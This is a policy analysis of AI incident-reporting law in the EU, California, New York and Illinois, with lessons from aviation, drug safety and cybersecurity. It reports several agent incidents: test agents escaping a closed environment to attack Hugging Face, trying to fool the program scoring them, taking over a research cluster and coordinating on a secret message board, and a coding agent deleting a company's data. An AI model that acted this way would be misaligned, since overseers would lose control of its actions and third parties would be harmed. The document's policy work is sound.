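| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk |
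| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 |
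| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside assessment | Not in the article itself, but the code of practice asks for it | For some systems, before sale | No | No | Yearly audit of large developers |

The EU figures for fines come from the law firm Latham & Watkins, which adds that regulators can restrict or withdraw a product and that affected users may sue.

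### What the three states count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
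- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If someone stole a leading model's weights, these laws would require the developer to report the theft only if somebody got hurt. California's act is inconsistent on this, because its whistleblower section also counts a theft that damages property.

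In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) raise a strong objection to the fourth part of the definition. The laws make greater risk a condition of reporting, but officials often need a report to find out whether an incident shows greater risk. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Because "unexpected" is a vague word for a law that imposes fines, they want regulators to have the power to refine the list.

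Earlier versions of New York's law were broader. Developers would have had to report events including "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The earlier wording would have come much closer to covering the Hugging Face attack, in which the controls meant to keep OpenAI's agents offline failed.

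### When the clock starts, and who hears

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The New York and Illinois rule makes it harder to delay a report until an internal investigation is complete. OpenAI waited to tell Australia about the Medicare breach so that it could complete its investigation first.

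The report due within 72 hours can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and can file an amended report later. The forms in all three states must also ask whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents could have a more relaxed timetable, with a simple notice first if a full report would get in the way of containing the damage. A short report within 72 hours is close to this arrangement.

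Such a report would leave most of the important questions unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether the company had missed earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want the authorities to have the power to investigate them. New York's new office can at least make rules asking for more information after an incident.

None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the affected party. If all three had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to inform three American state governments but not Services Australia. The 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn the police or another suitable public body, and only when someone's life or physical safety is in immediate danger.

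Reports are exempt from the states' public records laws, so outsiders will see only the yearly summaries. These may be too vague to be very useful in the early years, because a summary of one or two incidents can't include much detail without identifying the company. The public can also file reports, but the authorities are only required to review those from developers.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also have to send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could be more informative than the incident reports, because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, but the companies write the assessments themselves. New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas the sharing rules in California and Illinois mention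 incident reports but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits, arguing that the federal government is better placed to act on threats to national security.

The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it.

### The audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the rest of the act closely follows the laws in California and New York.

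From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying.

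The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state receives only the redacted copy, but the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

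This improves on purely voluntary assessment, and a developer that skips the audit can face a fine. But the audit checks compliance with only one section of the act, which requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor also judges the developer against a framework the developer wrote, so it could correctly find full compliance with a weak framework.

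The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that led to lenient audits of factories in Gujarat. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has only begun to write such standards for frontier AI. The act creates no body to accredit auditors or inspect their work.

California considered a similar rule. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*. The final act does not include this requirement. In California and New York, a large developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how much they were involved with each new model, but it can satisfy the disclosure rule by stating that they were not involved.

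### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

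- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than the American one, since a single serious injury or breach of fundamental rights is enough to meet it. But it doesn't cover an agent that goes far beyond its limits without doing serious harm. Companies have complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

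The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its chapter on safety sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report within |
|---|---|
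| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category is especially important for agents because it applies even when no one is hurt. The same chapter calls for independent outsiders to evaluate developers' most powerful models, except when a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories in the EU are therefore closer to being required to have outside testing than developers in California or New York, although the exceptions are open to interpretation.

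The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 73, were due to apply from August 2026, but companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to show compliance. Lawmakers adopted an amending law on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, Article 73 will have little practical effect on most agents.

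The amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that when the same company makes both a system and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office now has sole charge of supervising the system and receives reports of serious incidents. OpenAI would report a serious incident with its own high-risk agent to the AI Office, while a recruitment company that built a similar agent on OpenAI's model would generally report to a national authority.

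### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. According to GovAI, state officials concluded that the attack fell below their threshold. The first and third parts of the definition don't apply because nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far too small for the second. Only the fourth part could apply, and Arnold and Llerena, who examined it in July, thought it unclear whether it did. The table adds evidence published in August by OpenAI and the outside investigators.

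| What the definition requires | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, and most wanted to fool the program that scored their test | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and the investigators found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from humans |
| An aim of subverting controls or monitoring | They reached the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent | Fooling a program that scores a test is arguably not the same as subverting a safety control |
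| Outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | OpenAI had told the agents to break into systems and switched off some safeguards |
| A materially greater catastrophic risk | The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control | Hugging Face's losses were a long way from $1 billion |

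An incident has to meet all four conditions, so the officials' conclusion is defensible. But a reporting law that leaves out this attack is too narrow. The agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters might meet the second condition more clearly, since it could have affected monitoring.

The result would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws, which share the definition. If the attack had qualified, it would also have been unclear when their 72-hour reporting period began. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, but it had found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. A regulator might argue that the earlier finding already gave OpenAI grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

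In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable, although future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the attack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

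A separate dispute is whether the Act covers tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the companies' tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI had meant to keep its test in a closed environment. The Act does not make clear whether the exemption still applies when the agents leave that environment by themselves.

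The exemption more plausibly covers the unreleased research model behind most of the attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on the market at the time. A broad reading would be unfortunate, because it would remove the duty to report in the settings where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

The best reason to think OpenAI was right to notify the AI Office is that it had promised to follow the code of practice, whose five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. That promise is weaker than a clear duty in the Act, and a company that had not signed the code could more easily have stayed silent.

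### Did the EU open an investigation?

Accounts of the enforcement differ. On 14 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told an audience in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent out requests for information, but she did not name any companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding them insufficient.

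Other outlets described this in different ways. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office "opened an investigation", as does Punto Informatico in its headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, mentions only a demand for information. These reports are not all independent, because Fischer and Presta link to the Euronews article, and Constantin relies on it and notes that The Next Web had not verified it.

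Two other details suggest a broad round of questions. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. Providers of the most powerful models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests or separate ones about their incidents.

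The official statements confirm requests for information, but there is no good public evidence that the Commission has opened formal proceedings against either company. It is fair to say the Commission is "investigating" in the everyday sense of asking questions.

According to Virkkunen, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. This power could matter more for outside assessment than any American law, because the company would not choose the assessor. The AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

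### Promises, bills and inquiries

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test. Criminal law does not make up for this, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent acts without instructions, it is hard to identify anyone who intended the access.

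The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump released on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. The October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA is also voluntary, and so is the industry's proposal for an exchange called SAFE.

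Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Pending, in a revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
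| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Pending | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is separate from the industry's SAFE exchange, despite the name. It would come closest to the outside assessment that Brundage and colleagues propose for their higher assurance levels, because evaluators would work inside the companies and would not depend on them for payment. Its liability rule would help victims such as Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, state laws would remain the main American rules until well into 2028.

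Federal officials can already use consumer protection law to demand information from AI companies. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

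In an inquiry, the FTC can obtain internal records that companies have not made public, but inquiries are designed to find violations of the law, not the technical cause of an incident. The FTC could also put some pressure on companies to keep voluntary promises, because a company that publicly commits to outside audits and then avoids them risks being accused of deceiving its customers. The three state laws similarly prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

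Australia is at an earlier stage. Its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review in November 2026, but any recommendation meant to bind companies would still need a law or an agreement with the companies.

### Who is left out

The PocketOS deletion would not have triggered a report under any of these laws. PocketOS was a deployer and had not trained a model. Anthropic had trained one, but nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk materialized. In the EU, an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system, and a temporary loss of booking data would probably not count as serious harm to property. Railway, which hosted the data, would not have had to report the deletion either.

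The state laws bind only developers that train frontier models, so they do not cover companies that only test other people's models. Irregular's tests, for example, led to incidents at several developers. A developer would have to report a qualifying incident once it knew of one, but Irregular would not have to report to anyone in government.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's approach has a basic flaw. The law bases reporting duties on the amount of computing used in training, but an agent's danger also depends on what it can do without supervision, where it is used and which tools it has. They propose using those factors instead. They report that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

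Their most worrying example involves open models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Such a model may need too little computing to count as a frontier model. Even if it does count, its developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. The developer would have a duty to report incidents, but the deadline would start running only if someone told the developer what had happened.

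Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys an agent. They also want incident reports to follow common standards, partly because models that learn by trial and error have an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents. They write that New York's law requires regular audits. The final text does not require them, but this does not affect their main argument.

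Computing power does have advantages as a threshold. A company can work out before training whether the law will apply, and outsiders can estimate how much computing power was used. An agent's autonomy and tools are harder to measure, and deployers can change them. A rule based only on those factors could leave thousands of small businesses unsure whether they have to report.

The EU's approach is partly a compromise between the two. Article 55 covers the most powerful models, while Article 73 applies according to how a system is used, regardless of how much computing went into it. The Act also requires businesses that use high-risk systems to report any serious incident they identify to the provider and the authorities. This would cover some deployers and some agents built on open models, but only in the listed fields, and mostly not before December 2027.

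The American laws could change. California's act acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether others can verify it, so it will probably recommend keeping a computing threshold, though it could recommend a lower one. The act does not ask the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so even if the law covered more developers, they would have to report only the same very serious events.

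## What makes companies report their failures?

Current laws cover few agent incidents, so what others learn from a failure mostly depends on whether the company chooses to report it. A candid report can help other companies avoid the same failure, but it also gives injured people evidence for a lawsuit and shows regulators and rivals where the company is weak. Experts who met in December 2025 thought no single remedy was adequate, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. They expected punishment to discourage disclosure and voluntary schemes to miss serious harm. A duty to report might lead companies to write reports only to satisfy the rule.

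### The company's calculation

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company an amount *C* in legal claims and lost business. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the incident comes out anyway, which has probability *p*. In that case it pays *C* plus a penalty *S* for its silence. Reporting is cheaper when *C* < *p*(*C* + *S*), which means that the penalty has to exceed

*C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

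The table shows the result for an incident that would cost $2 million to report.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $18 million |
| 25% | More than $6 million |
| 50% | More than $2 million |
| 80% | More than $500,000 |

A fine of $1 million, the most that the three American state laws allow for a first violation, would be enough here only if the chance of discovery were above two in three. Real companies can't estimate these numbers so precisely, and some managers will report because they think it is right. But the calculation shows why fines alone may not work. Confidentiality and safe harbour reduce what a company loses by reporting, while whistleblowers and victims make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered.

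Staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI in July, because Hugging Face was already investigating the intrusion. The risk was lower for Anthropic, because most of the organisations its models had entered had noticed nothing. Anthropic told them anyway, but other companies might not.

### Penalties for silence: evidence from cybersecurity

By 2022 every US state required businesses to tell people when a security breach exposed their personal information, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. Some states also require businesses to report breaches to the state attorney general. A 2023 analysis by Kesari, cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that this second requirement reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. It probably did so by deterring careless security, so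 requiring companies to report may reduce harm even if nobody learns much from the reports.

Kesari also found that when states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies used the exemption even if the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers similarly denied that defects existed or affected safety when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Companies could also dispute what counts as a "materially greater" risk under the state AI laws.

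Evidence on liability protection in cybersecurity is much thinner. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. When Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025, the government had not finished the detailed rules or the liability protections, so there were no results to judge. But fear of lawsuits is known to make some firms deliberately keep fewer records. A duty to report agent incidents could therefore lead companies to record less, unless it came with the data-preservation rules that GovAI recommends.

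The comparison with data breaches has limits. After personal data is stolen, thousands of people may notice fraud and complain, so researchers can measure the harm without relying on the companies. An agent that enters a server and breaks nothing produces no such complaints. A company that suffers a breach can also present itself as the victim of a crime, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system has to admit to being the source.

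### Aviation: separating learning from punishment

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system to warn everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

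The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. AOPA, a pilots' association, explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA recognised people would not trust a programme run by the body that punishes them. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over airlines, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

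A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA puts their name on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes identifying details and destroys the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The report is *confidential* at first, because NASA knows who sent it but won't tell the FAA, and becomes *anonymous* once NASA no longer knows who sent it. This order lets analysts question the pilot, which they couldn't do if the report were anonymous from the start.

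The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish the reporter. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
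- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither confidentiality nor a waiver, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Gailmard and colleagues say ASRS shields reporters from civil liability, but the FAA's document covers only the FAA's own penalties and doesn't mention lawsuits by injured people.

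NASA says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received only 8,846 in February 2026. In its early days, it averaged about 400 a month. It has now received more than 2.3 million reports in total, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge a confusing marking near a runway. NASA can't order such changes. The number of reports is good evidence that people trust the system, but nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented.

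The US railway regulator copied the model and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality are therefore not enough by themselves to get most companies to join.

AI companies have even less reason to join. Pilots report to protect their licences, and AI developers have no equivalent licence. One pilot's report can be hard to trace among thousands, but a report about agents is easier to trace because a few large developers hold most of the evidence. An anonymous account of 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board would have pointed to OpenAI at once. Investigators need the original logs, so destroying them would also be a mistake. The company could keep them while the receiving body deleted the reporter's name.

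The FAA's condition that a violation be inadvertent would also need changing, because almost every agent incident is inadvertent from the company's point of view. A better test would be whether staff ignored warnings. The ten-day limit would be easier to apply to AI agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face at once but took about a month to write to Services Australia.

A government AI institute could take NASA's role. The Future Society notes that these institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while many regulators have enforcement powers but lack the expertise. It also suggests that trusted intermediaries collect reports from several companies and share anonymised lessons. It wants governments to assure companies that they can exchange safety information without breaking competition law. This assurance should cover only failures and fixes, because the largest developers could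 otherwise use the exchanges to coordinate against smaller rivals.

If the body that learns from incident reports is separate from the regulator that punishes, the regulator might not hear about a serious danger. NASA deals with this by telling the FAA about urgent hazards as soon as it has removed the names from the reports. In AI, removing a company's name would often do little to hide its identity, so the company would have to rely on the regulator's promise not to use the report against it.

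### Medicine: how much goes unreported

Most countries rely partly on doctors to volunteer reports of suspected drug reactions. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and compared their findings with the reports received. At the median, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

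Even life-threatening drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme. It also cites a much higher rate at an Australian centre, where 71.6% of severe skin reactions led to a report. Harmful events involving medical devices often go unreported too. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered such an event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap is approximate.

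By comparison, the FAA receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike is easier to recognise than a drug reaction, and several people at an airport can report the same strike.

Legal duties help increase the number of reports. By one estimate, medical device manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration because the law requires them to. But companies' reports can still be misleading. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

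The 94% figure is a poor guide to how AI developers will report. Doctors are busy and often unsure whether a drug caused a symptom, whereas a developer can have software search its logs. The figure is probably a better guide to small deployers, who will restore their data and get back to work. They may complain to a supplier and never contact the government. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. Companies such as Cursor will therefore often hear of an agent's failure before any regulator does, so a useful rule would require them to pass serious complaints on to the regulator.

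Researchers could measure under-reporting in medicine because they could study patients without going through the drug companies. Nobody outside an AI developer can count its incidents in the same way. An auditor with access to the developer's logs could sample them at random, look for incidents and check how many the company had reported. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used a similar comparison to find missing transcripts. Regular checks would also make it riskier for a company to leave incidents unreported.

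### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report, or has never properly investigated. The Future Society recommends that whistleblower laws cover foreseeable dangers as well as harm that has already happened. It also wants the law to void confidentiality agreements when companies use them to stop staff from going to the authorities. For staff whose managers don't respond, it suggests a protected internal reporting route outside the normal chain of management.

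California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rule would probably have given little protection to an employee who noticed Anthropic's first stray visa application, because the danger was so small.

Promising anonymity may not reassure such an employee. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that people fear identification and reprisals even in anonymous systems. If only five people saw an alert, their employer can guess who reported it. A ban on retaliation, with a real remedy for anyone who loses their job for reporting, is therefore more useful than an anonymous web form.

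Whistleblowers are mainly useful for telling a regulator which records to demand. They can't replace company reports, because they may know only part of the story and could get into legal trouble for copying logs that contain customers' data.

### Does safe harbour protect the careless?

Gailmard and colleagues propose to protect companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. They also suggest rewarding companies for reporting, for example with technical help or access to combined data from the whole industry.

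The safe harbour's exception for wilful negligence is too narrow. Companies could still be excused for ordinary carelessness, which is probably a more common cause of incidents than deliberate wrongdoing. For example, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. A regulator might consider that careless, but would struggle to prove it was wilful.

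Some proposals go further and restrict victims' lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines two bills as they stood in August 2025. California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would have protected developers who published detailed documentation from claims over errors made while licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, were using their systems. Both bills offered protection in exchange for audits or transparency rather than incident reports, but the objections apply to both kinds of exchange.

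Haykel's main objection is that the science of making agents reliable is too immature. Even OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop its Operator agent from making an unauthorised purchase. If the best-equipped companies can't guarantee that their safeguards work, immunity leaves the public to bear the losses from their failures. Haykel also worries that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient, and that the most dangerous developers would not take part.

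Supporters of immunity can reply that victims seldom have much chance in court anyway. A victim has to show which company in a long supply chain caused the harm, and courts have no settled standard of reasonable care for agents. The victim's own mistakes can also defeat a claim. In four states and the District of Columbia, a person who was even 1% at fault can recover nothing. In 33 others, a person loses the claim once their share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A negligence claim by PocketOS could fail for that reason alone, given its stray token and outdated backup.

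This reply also weakens the case for immunity. If victims rarely win lawsuits, companies have less to fear from reporting candidly and need less protection to do so.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A narrower safe harbour would protect the report but leave the company responsible for what it did. A court could not use the report as evidence. A victim's lawyers could not demand a copy, but they could still demand the company's logs and question its staff. Attaching an existing log to a report would not make the log secret. The company would lose the protection if it filed the report late, knowingly included false information, or destroyed records.

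There is some evidence that legal protection for incident reports would encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. But the survey didn't measure whether physicians actually reported more. A company's lawyers may also be more cautious than physicians, because the company could still be punished for the conduct it reported.

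Secrecy is a problem for victims who don't know that an agent harmed them, because they won't know to ask for the logs. The company should therefore have a separate duty to tell them what happened, and that notice should have no special protection. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI would have given Services Australia the basic facts and sent its frank analysis of its own mistakes to the body that collects lessons.

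Haykel describes other limited shields. One would cap the damages a certified developer could owe, which keeps some deterrence but could leave the worst-affected victims without full compensation. Another would block claims only from those who had contracts with the developer. Customers who chose to use an agent would accept some risk, while bystanders such as Hugging Face could still sue. This is fairer, though a small customer may have had little choice about the terms.

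Compensation could also come from a fund that pays without anyone having to prove fault. The US vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s using money from the industry. A fund for agent incidents might make developers less careful if it replaced lawsuits entirely. The US oil spill fund avoids this by paying victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from that company. A similar AI fund would help victims such as the car-rental firms that lost their bookings. But to set sensible contributions, its managers would need the incident reports that companies are now reluctant to file, because they would have to know how often agents do harm and how much it costs.

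## How could one reporting channel work across borders?

A company willing to report an incident still has to work out whom to tell, and one agent can involve several countries. Suppose a French travel company uses an agent built on a Californian developer's model. The agent runs on a rented server in Ireland and mistakenly cancels hundreds of bookings at a Japanese hotel chain. The hotels can see the damage but may not know an agent caused it. The travel company knows what it asked the agent to do, the server's owner knows who rented it, and the developer may hold the agent's written reasoning.

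California would not require a report because nobody was hurt, and EU regulators would probably not count the cancellations as serious harm. If the harm had been worse, the developer might have had to report it in both places, with different forms, deadlines and rules on who may read the reports. The Japanese government might still have heard about the incident only from the hotels. Real incidents are also reported to some authorities and not others. GovAI notes that OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack but did not have to tell California.

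A unified reporting channel would have one entry point, or several linked ones that share a format, so that a report reaches every authority that needs it.

### Three designs

Governments could create a single international body that receives reports from companies everywhere. The closest examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO), but both rely on governments to notify them of emergencies.

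Alternatively, each company could report to an authority in its own country, and the national authorities could pass reports to one another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU does this for cyberattacks on essential services. An operator sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. National response teams share technical information through a network. A separate crisis group, EU-CyCLONe, steps in when an incident is more than one member state can handle or significantly affects at least two. EU members share a legislature and a court, so this would be harder to arrange between, say, Australia and the United States.

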